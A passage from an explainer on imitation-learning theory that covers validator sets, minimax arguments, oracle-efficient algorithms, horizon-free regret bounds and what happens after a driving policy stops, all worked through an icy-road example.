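A target of 10 per cent, for example, needs sets of at most ten validators, however large the version space is.

The proof sets up a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The challenger picks a policy π from the version space, possibly at random from a distribution p. The validator player picks a set of K policies from the version space, possibly at random from a distribution q over such sets. The challenger's payoff is the expected late-stop rate, which the validator player tries to keep low.

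The learner is in the position of a validator player who moves first. It has to commit to q, and the expert's policy might turn out to be the one against which q does worst. But von Neumann's *minimax theorem*, which Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, use for games of this kind, guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has a single value when both players may randomise. It does not matter who commits first:

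min_q max_p E[L(π, Φ)] = max_p min_q E[L(π, Φ)].

The right-hand side is much easier to bound because there the validator player knows the challenger's distribution p before choosing. Goel and colleagues have the validator player copy p by drawing all K validators independently from it.

Consider one test trajectory T. The challenger's policy and the K validators are now K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The set stops late only if the challenger's policy disagrees with π₀ strictly earlier than all K validators do. By symmetry, each of the K + 1 draws has the same probability of being strictly the earliest. At most one of them can be, so these equal probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore

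Pr[τ_π(T) < τ_Φ(T)] ≤ 1/(K + 1).

This holds on every trajectory, so it holds for the average over all n. The right-hand side of the minimax equation is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), and so is the left-hand side, since the two are equal. A single q therefore keeps the late-stop rate at or below 1/(K + 1) against every policy. Since K is at least 1/ρ, this bound is less than ρ.

In the icy example, suppose the challenger picks each of the four policies with probability 1/4 and the validator player copies this with K = 2. On trip 1, the set stops late in two cases. Either the challenger draws the bridge policy and neither validator is the bridge policy, or the challenger draws the junction policy and each validator is the bend or hill policy. The probability of a late stop is 1/4 × (3/4)² + 1/4 × (1/2)² = 13/64, or about 0.20, and it is the same on the other two trips. It is below 1/3 because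 the earliest step is often a tie, which does not count as a late stop.

In general, the bound of 1/(K + 1) can hardly be improved. Suppose 100 policies disagree with π₀ at 100 different steps of each trip, and every possible order of those policies occurs on exactly one trip. Any policy outside a pair of validators then comes before both on exactly one third of the trips. If the challenger picks uniformly, it picks a policy outside the pair 98 per cent of the time, so every pair has an average late-stop rate of about 0.327.

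The proof uses only the steps at which policies first disagree with π₀, not the number of states or actions, the length of the trip, or the size of Π. Goel and colleagues state a general version for any set of lists of n whole numbers, which they also use for policies that choose their actions at random.

The lemma covers only the n trips in the film and only policies in the version space. It also bounds an average over random draws, so an individual set could still be bad. Goel and colleagues deal with bad draws in step 4 of the algorithm by requiring an average late-stop rate of η/2, where η is a tolerance set by the user. A nonnegative quantity can exceed twice its average at most half the time (Markov's inequality), so if the average against the expert's policy is η/2, the probability that a single set has a rate above η is at most one half. The merged set stops at least as early as each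 set that went into it, so its rate can exceed η only if all of theirs do. With seven independent draws, the probability of that is at most 1/128.

In the icy example, merging works quickly because any two different pairs of the bridge, bend and hill policies together contain all three. The merged set stops at steps 3, 4 and 5, so it is never late against any of the four policies.

### Finding the distribution by repeated play

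The minimax theorem guarantees that q exists but doesn't say how to find it. Goel and colleagues compute an approximation by simulating many rounds of the game:

1. Start with any distribution p¹ over the version space.
2. In round t, draw K policies independently from pᵗ. These form the validator set Φᵗ.
3. Give each policy π in the version space a payoff uᵗ(π) = L(π, Φᵗ), the share of test trips on which Φᵗ stops later than π first disagrees with π₀.
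4. Update pᵗ to pᵗ⁺¹ so that policies with high payoffs become more likely.
5. After T rounds, return the distribution that picks each of the sets Φ¹, …, Φᵀ with probability 1/T.

A policy that the current validators miss gets a high payoff, which makes it more likely to become a validator itself in later rounds.

The update in step 4 has to be a *no-regret algorithm*. Regret here belongs to the simulated game and has nothing to do with the car's costs on the road. It is the gap between the challenger's total payoff and what the best single policy would have earned over the same rounds. If Reg_T bounds this gap after T rounds, then for every π

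(1/T) Σₜ uᵗ(π) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ E_{π′∼pᵗ}[uᵗ(π′)] + Reg_T/T.

The left-hand side is exactly the late-stop rate against π under the distribution that the algorithm returns. The first term on the right is the challenger's average payoff. In each round the validators are copies of the challenger's distribution, so the symmetry argument limits the expected payoff to 1/(K + 1). The validators drawn in a particular run may be unlucky, which adds at most √(log(1/δ)/(2T)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The late-stop rate against every policy is therefore at most

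1/(K + 1) + √(log(1/δ)/(2T)) + Reg_T/T.

The last two terms shrink as T grows. Goel and colleagues run the game until their sum is below a chosen slack ξ. Because the validator player copies the challenger instead of finding its best reply, the guarantee can be worse than the best possible rate. In the icy example with K = 2, copying limits the challenger's expected payoff to about 0.20, whatever its distribution. The method therefore guarantees a worst-case rate of about 0.20 plus the slack, although a rate of 1/6 is possible.

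The simplest suitable update is *Hedge*. It gives each policy a weight, multiplies the weight after each round by a factor that grows with the policy's payoff, and makes pᵗ proportional to the weights. Suppose the four icy policies start with equal weights and the first draw selects the bridge and bend policies. The payoffs are 0 for those two and 1/3 for the hill and junction policies. If Hedge multiplies each weight by e raised to 0.3 times the payoff, the hill and junction policies' shares of the total weight each rise from 25 to about 26.2 per cent.

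Hedge's regret is at most √(2T log|Π|), so the number of rounds needed grows as (log|Π| + log(1/δ))/ξ². With a slack of ξ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 18,400 rounds are enough for a million policies and about 32,000 for a trillion. The number of rounds does not depend on the length of the trip.

But Hedge has to update the weight of every policy in every round. For a class with 1,000 yes-or-no settings, it would need only about 600,000 rounds, but the class contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, more than any computer could store weights for. Hedge therefore gives an explicit way to find the validators only if the learner can list all the policies.

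### Replacing the list of policies with a search

In machine learning, a training program usually searches the class for a policy that does well on a dataset, without listing and trying every policy. Theorists call an idealised program of this kind an *optimisation oracle* and ask whether a learner can succeed with a reasonable number of calls to it.

Choosing the challenger by calling the oracle in every round for the policy with the highest total payoff so far fails because the choice is predictable. In the validator game, it would also make all K draws the same policy, so the set would effectively contain a single validator.

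*Follow the perturbed leader* fixes this by adding random noise to each policy's total payoff before picking the policy with the highest total. Its basic form draws a separate random number for every policy, which is as impractical as Hedge's list of weights. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) draw a smaller set of N random numbers and add a different combination of them to each policy's payoff. A table with one row per policy and N columns specifies these combinations.

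Goel and colleagues use a separate random number, α_{j,c}, for each step c of each test trip j, so N = nH. A policy receives α_{j,c} as a bonus if it first disagrees with π₀ on trip j at step c or earlier. The icy example has 3 × 10 = 30 random numbers. The bridge policy receives the eight numbers for steps 3 to 10 of trip 1. The junction policy receives twelve, for steps 7 to 10 of all three trips.

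Dudík and colleagues' method works if the table meets two conditions. The first is that no two rows are the same, because the noise could not separate policies with identical rows. Here, two policies always have different rows if they first disagree with π₀ at different steps on at least one trip. The bridge and junction policies, for instance, differ at steps 3 to 6 of trip 1. If two policies never differ in this way, the game can't distinguish them either, and Goel and colleagues treat them as one.

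The noise must also look like data, so that the oracle can process it without modification. To create the bonus α_{j,c}, Goel and colleagues add an invented round to the record of past play. In it, the validators stop at step c + 1 on trip j and at step 1 on every other trip. No policy can disagree with π₀ before step 1, so a policy earns something from this round only if it disagrees within the first c steps of trip j, in which case it earns 1/n. Weighting the round by nα_{j,c} makes the bonus exactly α_{j,c}.

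Each call to the oracle uses fresh noise and produces one random policy. The validator set needs K independent draws, so each round of the game takes K calls.

### Trips as bags of states

In each round, the oracle must find the policy in the version space with the highest total payoff, including the bonuses. Goel and colleagues show that this problem is a form of *multiple-instance learning*, in which the data comes in bags and a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive.

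For each trip j and step c, there is a bag that contains the first c states of the trip. A state is positive for a policy if the policy disagrees with π₀ there. The bag is therefore positive exactly when the policy first disagrees at step c or earlier. Its weight is

w_{j,c} = (the number of past rounds in which the validators stopped on trip j at step c + 1) + nα_{j,c},

and the oracle has to find the policy whose positive bags have the largest total weight.

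Suppose the only past round used the bridge and bend policies as validators, which stopped at steps 3, 4 and 11 on trips 1, 2 and 3. Ignoring the noise, three bags have a weight of 1: the first two states of trip 1, the first three states of trip 2, and all ten states of trip 3. The hill and junction policies disagree with π₀ somewhere on trip 3, so each scores 1. The bridge and bend policies score 0, because each first disagrees with π₀ one step after the relevant bag ends. Dividing these scores by the three trips gives the earlier payoffs of 1/3 and 0.

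Each state in the labelled demonstrations adds the constraint that a bag containing only that state must be negative, because every policy in the version space must agree with π₀ there.

For a finite set of actions, a second version does not require a special class of "disagreement" rules. It pairs each state in a bag with every action that π₀ would not take there, and the bag is positive if the policy chooses one of those actions. This multiplies the size of each bag by the number of actions minus one. The size stays the same if the only actions are braking and keeping going, but with 16 actions the bags are 15 times as large.

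In Rejectron's search, every disagreement on an accepted test state raised a policy's score. In this search, a policy that disagrees with π₀ at steps 8, 9 and 10 of a trip scores no more than one that disagrees only at step 8. The search must therefore look for policies that disagree early in many trips, and how much a disagreement at one state adds to the score depends on what the policy does in the rest of the trip. Ordinary training programs add up errors over separate examples, so they do not solve this problem directly.

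### How efficient is the computation?

Goel and colleagues call the method oracle-efficient, which Dudík and colleagues define as running in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step. The validator game meets this definition, but the polynomial is very large.

With nH random numbers, the regret after T rounds is of order nH√T. The average regret per round is then of order nH/√T, and bringing it below the slack ξ takes on the order of

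T ≈ (nH/ξ)²

rounds. For the toy example with three trips of ten steps and a slack of 0.05, that is 360,000 rounds, compared with about 4,000 for Hedge. For 1,000 trips of 600 steps, the length of the 30-second recordings in CARLA, it is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. At a thousand rounds a second, this would take more than 4,500 years. These figures ignore constant factors, but no plausible constant would make the guarantee practical.

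So the horizon affects the amount of computation needed, but not the amount of data. Doubling the length of the trips quadruples the number of rounds, and each round also takes more computation because there are twice as many bags and they are longer on average. Greater accuracy increases the number of rounds even faster. The number of test trips needed for a regret of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so if ξ shrinks in proportion to ε, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁶, and halving ε multiplies it by 64.

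This is an upper bound for one particular way of sharing the noise, and the game may settle much sooner in practice. One of Dudík and colleagues' auction examples suggests a way to improve the bound. The learner sets a minimum price for each bidder on a scale of m levels, and a simple table gives a regret proportional to m. They reduce this factor to log m by attaching a random number to each binary digit of the price. Stopping steps are also points on a scale, so the same trick would replace H with log H.

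It does not carry over directly. The bonuses have to look like past rounds of the game, and in any such round a policy that disagrees earlier earns at least as much as one that disagrees later. The last binary digit of the stopping step alternates between 0 and 1 as the step increases, so no combination of rounds can reproduce it. Another encoding might still work.

Theorists have also looked for better bounds outside this setting. *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) gives a version of the perturbed leader that, under a different condition on the table, has smaller regret when the best option has a small total loss. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies how many oracle calls a learner needs to predict yes-or-no labels one at a time. It finds that the VC dimension can bound the number of calls even when the best achievable regret depends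 on a much larger quantity. Neither result is about validators, but they make it less likely that (nH/ξ)² is the best possible bound.

However, some special structure is necessary. Hazan and Koren studied zero-sum games in which each player has N options and an oracle that instantly finds the best reply to any strategy of the opponent. They proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium without such structure takes time of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. That is about 1,000 steps for a million options, but 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for a policy class with 1,000 yes-or-no settings. Goel and colleagues avoid this running time because nH random numbers are enough to distinguish all the policies that matter in their game.

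The bigger doubt is whether anyone can build or approximate the oracle in practice. Goel and colleagues say this is unclear and describe multiple-instance learning as "somewhat of an exotic class of problem". Counting each oracle call as one step also hides how much computation the search takes.

The oracle must also be very precise. In Dudík and colleagues' analysis, if the policy it returns in each round has a total score that falls short of the best by some amount, the average regret rises by that same amount. After a million rounds with an average payoff of 0.1, the total score is about 100,000, so keeping the added regret to 0.05 requires finding a policy whose total score is within one part in two million of the best. Training a neural network in the usual way does not guarantee that precision.

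A cruder search might be enough in some cases. Dudík and colleagues extend their results to two types of oracle that reach only a fixed fraction of the best score. If a multiple-instance learner of one of these types always reached at least half the best score, the bound on the late-stop rate would double. Using about twice as many validators would compensate, but would cause more stops on ordinary trips. Goel and colleagues do not show that such a learner exists for policies of practical interest.

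Goel and colleagues do offer a way to use a more familiar oracle. If the learner runs Rejectron separately at each step of the trip, it needs only agnostic learning, or the weaker reliable learning that Kalai and Kanade studied. These problems can be hard too, but they are closer to ordinary training. However, the number of trajectories needed then grows with the square of the horizon, even when a trip's total cost is bounded by a constant. Goel and colleagues leave open whether every method has to choose between an easier search and less data, or only the two they analysed. In their own experiment, they picked three validators with a greedy heuristic instead of using either method.

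## What is guaranteed, and why does the data needed not grow with the task's length?

A cloned policy can go wrong on a long task because one mistake may lead to others. If the car drifts slightly, its view of the road no longer matches any in the expert's recordings. The policy is less reliable there, so the car may drift further. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and for years it seemed to mean that the number of demonstrations had to grow quickly with the task's length.

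### How the horizon got into the bounds

Suppose a driving policy disagrees with the expert at 1 in 10,000 of the states the expert visits, and a trip has 600 steps. If each mistake costs 1 and the car recovers at once, the average cost is 0.06 per trip. If the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, where it stays at a cost of 1 per step, the average cost is about 18 per trip. For a trip of H steps and a per-step error rate of e, the average cost is of order He in the first case and H²e in the second.

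Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the standard analysis to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. It has two steps. First, m demonstrations bring the per-step error rate down to about log|Π|/m. Second, the chance of a mistake somewhere on the trip is at most H times that rate, and a mistake costs at most C_max. The regret is therefore at most of order

H × C_max × log|Π| / m.

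If every step can cost up to 1, C_max equals H, and the number of demonstrations needed grows as H². Ross and Bagnell showed that the second step cannot be improved in general, even for a task with only three states. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that learning from recordings alone needs on the order of H²/ε trajectories in the worst case, at least when the expert may follow a different rule at every step.

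### Counting trips instead of steps

Either of the two steps can be tight on its own, but they cannot both be tight for a deterministic policy that fits the demonstrations exactly. Suppose the policy errs in 1 in 10,000 states and these errors are spread thinly over the trips. Then nearly 6 per cent of 600-step trips contain an error, and the policy would disagree with about 58 of 1,000 demonstrations, so the learner would have rejected it. The learner could still accept the policy if its errors were concentrated in a few trips, for example if it were wrong at every step of one trip in 10,000. The per-step error rate would be the same, but only one trip in 10,000 would contain an error.

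It is therefore better to count the trips on which the policy ever departs from the expert. If that share is larger than x, the chance that the policy fits all m demonstrations is at most (1 − x)^m, which is at most e^(−xm). Adding this up over all |Π| policies shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits departs from the expert on at most a share

x = log(|Π|/δ) / m

of trips. With log|Π| = 20, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 2.3 per cent, whether a trip has ten steps or ten thousand. A trip costs at most C_max, so the regret is at most 0.023 C_max.

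This argument needs one more fact, because x is a share of the expert's trips, while regret depends on the learner's trips. Foster and colleagues prove that a disagreement is equally likely whether the expert or the learner is driving. The analysis therefore no longer has to follow the learner into unfamiliar states, which removes the factor H.

Their main result covers a method already in common use, which picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability (equivalently, the smallest sum of log(1/probability), known as the *log loss*). For a deterministic expert in Π, the regret is at most

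8 C_max log(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. Two conditions keep H out of this bound: the total cost of a trip must be bounded, and so must the complexity of the policy class. When every step can cost up to 1, the bound grows linearly with H. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable even with two states, two actions and two policies, and even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

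The H² in Rajaraman and colleagues' result is consistent with this. One factor of H comes from log|Π|, which grows with H if the expert may follow a separate rule at each step, and the other comes from C_max.

The simple argument above depends on an exact fit. If training leaves an average disagreement of e per step, the regret can again reach C_max × H × e. Foster and colleagues point out that their log-loss bound has no such factor of H when training is imperfect. Part of the difference comes from the units, though, because they average disagreements over the steps of a trip but sum the log loss.

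They also trained policies to imitate neural-network experts in a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 and scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward. For a given number of demonstrations, regret stayed roughly constant in the walking task as H grew. In BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer trajectories contain more examples.

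In a third task, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and its regret rose with H. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task needing a more complex policy as the sequences get longer. They found that a measure of the size of the expert network's weights rose too. A simple lane-changing game showed a milder version of both effects. The explanation is plausible, but weight size is only a rough stand-in for log|Π|. The flat curves are good evidence that regret does not grow with H in tasks like walking, where step 500 is no harder than step 50, but the theory does not guarantee a flat curve for tasks that get harder as they get longer.

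### What it costs to check every step separately

All of this assumes that M and N are the same. Under a dynamics shift, the obvious approach is to run Rejectron once for each of the H steps and stop at the first state that the rule for that step rejects. Goel and colleagues analyse this as a baseline.

Each run has tolerance γ and uses unlabelled states drawn half from M and half from N. Its rate of undetected mistakes is at most γ on the mixture, so it is at most 2γ on either half. At each step in M, the learner has at most a γ chance of stopping and at most a 2γ chance of an undetected mistake. Over a whole trip in M, these add up to a stopping rate of at most 3Hγ. Over a whole trip in N, the chance of an undetected mistake is at most 2Hγ, and the regret is at most 2HC_max γ.

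To bring the regret down to ε, γ has to be about ε/(2HC_max). Rejectron needs on the order of log|Π|/γ² examples, and one trajectory supplies an example for every step, so the total is on the order of

H² C_max² log|Π| / ε²

trajectories. At H = 1,000, the factor H² is a million, even if the only possible cost is a single crash. For ordinary cloning, the same step-by-step reasoning would cost only a factor of H, because the data needed grows as 1/γ. Selective learning pays for every reduction in tolerance twice over, since the 1/ε² lower bound for PQ learning applies to each run.

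### The guarantee for whole trips

SeqRejectron drives with a base policy π₀ and stops when any validator in a small set Φ disagrees with it. The user chooses a tolerance η for late stops and a failure probability δ. The set then has at most

K = ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉

validators, where the brackets mean rounding up. The first factor is the number of sets the algorithm draws and merges, and the second is the size of each. Let

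Z = (K + 1) log|Π| + log(5/δ).

Goel and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

α_M(π₀, τ) ≤ 2Z/m

Regret_N(π₀, τ; c) ≤ C_max (η′ + √(2η′Z/n) + 3Z/n).

Here η′ = η + 2ξ, where ξ is the slack from computing the validators approximately. H does not appear in either bound.

The base policy and all the validators fit the m demonstrated trips exactly, so the stopping rule would not have fired on any of them. But the learner chose π₀ and Φ after seeing these trips, so this could be a coincidence. To rule that out, the proof has to cover every combination of π₀ and Φ the learner might have chosen.

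There are at most |Π|^(K+1) combinations of a base policy and K validators. If a combination would stop on more than a fraction Z/m of the expert's new trips, the chance that it never stops on m recorded expert trips is at most e^(−Z). Z is defined so that this bound, summed over all combinations, is at most δ/5.

A small validator set keeps Z small. If any subset of Π could serve as Φ, there would be 2^|Π| possibilities, and Z would have to include a term |Π| ln 2, the same term that spoils El-Yaniv and Wiener's coverage bound for large classes. For log|Π| = 20, or about 485 million policies, that term is about 336 million. With 154 validators, the term is instead (K + 1) log|Π|, which is 3,100.

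On the test side, the validator game guarantees only that Φ would have stopped late on at most a share η′ of the n filmed trips, so some late stops are possible. Goel and colleagues therefore use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which suits events that are rare but do occur. It introduces the two terms that contain n. The first is smaller when late stops are rarer, because the rate of a rare event varies less from sample to sample.

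### Identical until the first difference

The probabilities so far are for trips that the expert drives, but the guarantee is for trips that π₀ drives. Goel and colleagues connect the two with their *prefix coupling lemma*, which is the precise version of the fact that lets the learner estimate late stops from film of the expert. Let h\* be the step at which the rule stops the car or π₀ first departs from the expert, whichever comes first. Then any event determined by the history up to the state at step h\* has exactly the same probability under π₀ as under the expert, in any environment.

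The probability that a trip begins with a particular sequence of states is the probability of the first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the previous state and action. Before h\*, the two policies choose the same action in every state, so every factor in this product is the same for both. The proof does not require the learner to know the dynamics, or the dynamics of N to resemble those of M.

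Suppose the expert brakes on icy hills and π₀ does not. The car is equally likely to reach an icy hill before any validator stops it, whether the expert or π₀ is driving. The guarantee does not cover what happens on the way down, because by then the two have taken different actions.

Late stops are covered, so their rate on the expert's trips carries over to π₀. Goel and colleagues then split the trips in N into two groups. On trips where the stop comes in time, π₀ and the expert have the same expected cost up to the stop. On trips where it comes late, the car's extra cost is at most C_max. The stopped regret is therefore at most C_max times the late-stop rate.

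The stopping rate in M has a factor of 2 for a similar reason. The car may stop while it is still following the expert, with probability at most Z/m. It may also depart from the expert unnoticed, again with probability at most Z/m, and then reach states where the validators trigger a stop.

If the shift is limited, the same lemma also bounds how often the learner stops in N. Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's state trajectories in M and in N. The stopping rate in N is at most the sum of Z/m, d, and the bound on the late-stop rate. One-step problems have no late-stop term because the learner's action cannot lead it to other states.

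### The bound in numbers

Corollary 3.2 chooses η to balance the terms when m = n:

η = √(6 ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ log|Π| / n).

Both the stopping rate and the regret divided by C_max then shrink as √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. Take log|Π| = 20, m = n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the slack ξ is negligible. The calculation goes as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sets drawn | log₂(100), rounded up | 7 |
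| η | √(6 × 7 × 20 / 100,000) | 0.092 |
| Size of each set | 2/η, rounded up | 22 |
| Validators, at most | 7 × 22 | 154 |
| Z | 155 × 20 + ln 100 | about 3,105 |
| Stopping rate in M, at most | 2Z/m | 6.2% |
| Stopped regret, at most | C_max × (0.092 + 0.075 + 0.093) | 0.26 C_max |

If the only cost is 1 for a crash, the bound allows the car up to 26 more crashes per hundred icy trips than the expert would have under the same stopping rule. That guarantee is too weak to justify putting the car on the road. Reducing the bound to 0.01 C_max takes about 67 million trajectories of each kind. With the same 100,000 demonstrations and no shift, the trip-counting argument for plain cloning bounds the regret by 0.00023 C_max, so protecting against an arbitrary shift makes the bound more than a thousand times larger.

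The constants in these bounds are large, although the rate matches the lower bound for PQ learning. They are large partly because the proof allows for every combination of 155 policies the learner could have chosen. The actual stopping rate and regret may be far lower than these bounds.

The two kinds of data affect different bounds. With ten times as many labelled demonstrations and the same film, the bound on the stopping rate falls to 0.6 per cent and the bound on the regret does not change. A larger η means fewer validators, which lowers the bound on the stopping rate but raises the bound on the regret. At η = 0.2, the bounds are 2.8 per cent and 0.32 C_max.

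Even unlimited film would not help much here. The regret bound would approach η C_max, and the stopping bound would be about 560/(ηm). Leaving out C_max, their product is about 560/m for any η, so with 100,000 demonstrations the best balance is about 7.5 per cent for each.

A learner can check its stopping rate on demonstrations it has set aside, so it does not have to rely on the theorem. If π₀ agrees with the expert and with all the validators on 1,000 fresh trips in M, the stopping rate is at most about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The learner cannot check the late-stop rate in N, which is the weakest number in the calculation, because the film does not show what the expert did.

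### When the horizon comes back

"Horizon-free" means that the number of trajectories needed does not grow with the task's length, but longer trajectories still take longer to record. A hundred thousand 30-second drives take about 830 hours to record, while the same number of one-hour drives takes 100,000 hours.

The number of trajectories needed can also depend on the horizon H through the costs. If every step of a 600-step trip can cost up to 1, the bound of 0.26 C_max allows an extra cost of 156 per trip. Reducing that to 1 would take about 2.4 billion trajectories of each kind, because the number needed for a fixed total regret grows as C_max², which here is H². For plain cloning of a deterministic expert, the number grows only as H here, because regret shrinks as 1/m. The H² factor disappears if ε is a tolerance for the average cost per step, because the allowed total then also grows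 with H.

The complexity of the policy class can bring it back too. A neural network that applies the same weights at every step has a log|Π| that does not depend on H. If the learner instead fits separate parameters for each step, the logarithms add up:

log|Π| = log|Π₁| + … + log|Π_H|.

If each of 600 steps has its own policy class Π_h with log|Π_h| = 20, then log|Π| is 12,000, and the same bounds require about 600 times as many trajectories as when log|Π| is 20. SeqRejectron's advantage over the stepwise method also shrinks from a factor of H² to a factor of H, because the stepwise method would only have to search one Π_h at a time.

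Sharing weights does not make log|Π| small. A log|Π| of 20 corresponds to about 29 yes-or-no settings. A network with a million 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of about 11 million if every combination of weights counts as a separate policy, and the regret bound of 0.26 C_max would then require about 55 billion trajectories. Finer measures of complexity might reduce this number, but Theorem 3.1 is stated for finite classes, and its bound uses the number of policies in the class. For policies of realistic size, the theorem is useful because it shows what the data requirement depends on.

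### Steering angles are real numbers

The theorem treats any difference between two actions as a disagreement. That suits a choice between braking and keeping going, but not a steering angle, which can vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. A learner that sees the function's exact value at n random points can estimate the rest to within about 1/n. But in the worst case it almost never gets the value at a new point exactly right, so its exact-match error is 1 however large n is.

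SeqRejectron would then stop the car almost immediately, because a validator that reproduces every recorded steering angle may still differ from π₀ by a hundredth of a degree at the next state. This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, because a class that allows such variation is infinite, and so is log|Π|.

The coupling lemma no longer applies if we ignore small differences, because two slightly different steering angles may lead to different next states. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this gap can grow exponentially, even in tasks that look harmless. In their construction, the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert steers and when nobody does.

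The learner's average error on the expert's own states can be as low as some small number ε_n in these tasks. Yet for any method that returns a smooth policy (deterministic, or with noise that does not depend on the state), there is a task in which the extra cost is at least a constant times the smaller of

1.05^H × ε_n

and a fixed threshold that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200.

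The proof resembles the icy junction. There are two possible cars, each with its own expert. Each expert's steering keeps their own car stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which car the learner has. A learner that never steered would keep either car stable, but it would not be imitating either expert. If the learner imitates, it destabilises one of the two cars, and small errors in that car grow at every step.

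The lower bound still applies to a learner that can stop. These tasks have no dynamics shift, so N is the same as M, and completeness requires the learner to finish nearly every trip. Its regret over full trips is at most its stopped regret plus C_max times its stopping rate. If both terms were small, the learner would have an ordinary policy with low regret, which the lower bound rules out once H is large enough. A selective learner that drives with smooth policies of this kind therefore cannot have a horizon-free guarantee for continuous actions in general.

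It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In Foster and colleagues' experiment, a walker with six continuous actions copied a deterministic expert, and its regret did not grow between 50 and 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Their lower bound does not cover some more complex policies. On a deliberately hard system, a diffusion policy, which generates its actions by a random process, accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and it did better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. However, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy on that system. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

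Another option is to round the actions, as many robot-learning systems already do by dividing each dimension of the action into bins. The number of actions is then finite, so exact agreement is possible again. But the recorded states came from the expert's unrounded actions, while the learner carries out rounded ones, and more data does not remove this mismatch. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the resulting error grows only polynomially with H if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy is smooth, meaning that similar states lead to similar probabilities over actions.

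Both conditions are hard to meet in selective imitation. Stability would have to hold in N, which is an assumption about the test dynamics, and on ice, for example, small steering errors may not die away. Smoothness is hard for a deterministic policy because at some point it has to switch from one rounded angle to the next, which is the largest possible jump in total variation distance. Cao and Xie allow a looser version that ignores small changes in the action. To meet the strict version, a policy has to shift its probabilities gradually from one angle to the other, so it must sometimes choose its action at random.

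## What happens after the learner stops?

Stopped regret does not include anything that happens after the learner stops. This makes it a good measure for machines that can halt harmlessly but a poor one for others, and the applications that Goel and colleagues have in mind include both kinds. A trading program with no open positions can stop placing orders, but if a program that chooses drug doses for sepsis stops, the patient still needs treatment. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in the next second whether or not anything is steering it, so the consequences of stopping depend on who takes over and what state the car is in by then.

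### When the expert takes over

Switched regret assumes that the expert takes over at the stop. The learner chooses the actions at steps 1 to τ − 1, and the expert chooses every action from step τ onwards. If π_sw is this combined policy, then

Regret_N^sw(π, τ; c) = J_N(π_sw; c) − J_N(π⋆; c),

where both terms count the cost of the whole trip. To see what this adds, let V be the cost the expert can expect from a given state until the end of the trip. Then

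switched regret = stopped regret + (average V where the learner stops − average V where the same rule would interrupt the expert).

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost. On 4 per cent of icy trips, the car goes over the crest of a hill without braking, and a validator stops it in the middle of a slide. The expert would have braked at the crest and never crashed. The stopped regret is zero because no crash happens before the stop. If the expert can rescue the car from three out of four such slides, V is 0.25 at these stops and the switched regret is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. If nobody can rescue the car, V is 1 and the switched regret is 0.04.

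Control engineers have methods for finding which states are recoverable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for example, computes the exact set of states from which a controller can guarantee that a safety constraint is satisfied. But as Goel and colleagues point out, such methods need an accurate model of the dynamics, which the learner does not have for N.

SeqRejectron is designed to avoid this problem by stopping before the car departs from the expert. If the policies are deterministic and the stop comes in time, the expert takes over in a state it would have reached anyway, and the rest of the trip costs the same on average. Only late stops can add to the cost, by at most C_max each. The regret bound in Theorem 3.1 therefore also holds for switched regret.

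The definition also assumes that the expert takes over instantly. *Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning from Human Intervention with Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Ling, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats delays in human intervention as a source of flawed training data. Here, delays also create steps that the guarantee doesn't cover. At 20 steps a second, a driver who needs two seconds to take the wheel misses 40 steps, during which either nobody is driving or π₀ is still driving after the validators objected.

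### Why only the part before the stop matters

When policies choose their actions at random, no single step clearly marks where the learner departs from the expert, so Goel and colleagues compare how likely each history is under the two policies. Their stopping rule for this case keeps a running total of how far each validator's action probabilities are from the base policy's, and stops the learner when any total exceeds a threshold. They apply this rule to both the learner and the expert and define D² as the squared Hellinger distance (a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two probability distributions differ) between the learner's and the expert's histories up to the stop. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds D², and Lemma 4.2 uses that to bound switched regret.

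The probability of a whole trip is the probability of its history up to the stop, multiplied by the probability of the rest given that history. In both cases the expert drives after the stop, so the rest has the same probability given the same history. Any difference between the two distributions over whole trips must come from before the stop, and the squared Hellinger distance between them is exactly D². Goel and colleagues can then apply a theorem that Foster and colleagues proved for policies that never stop. When C_max is at least 1, it gives

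Regret_N^sw ≤ √(6σ²D²) + O(C_max log(C_max/ε₀)) × D² + ε₀

for any ε₀ between 0 and 1/e.

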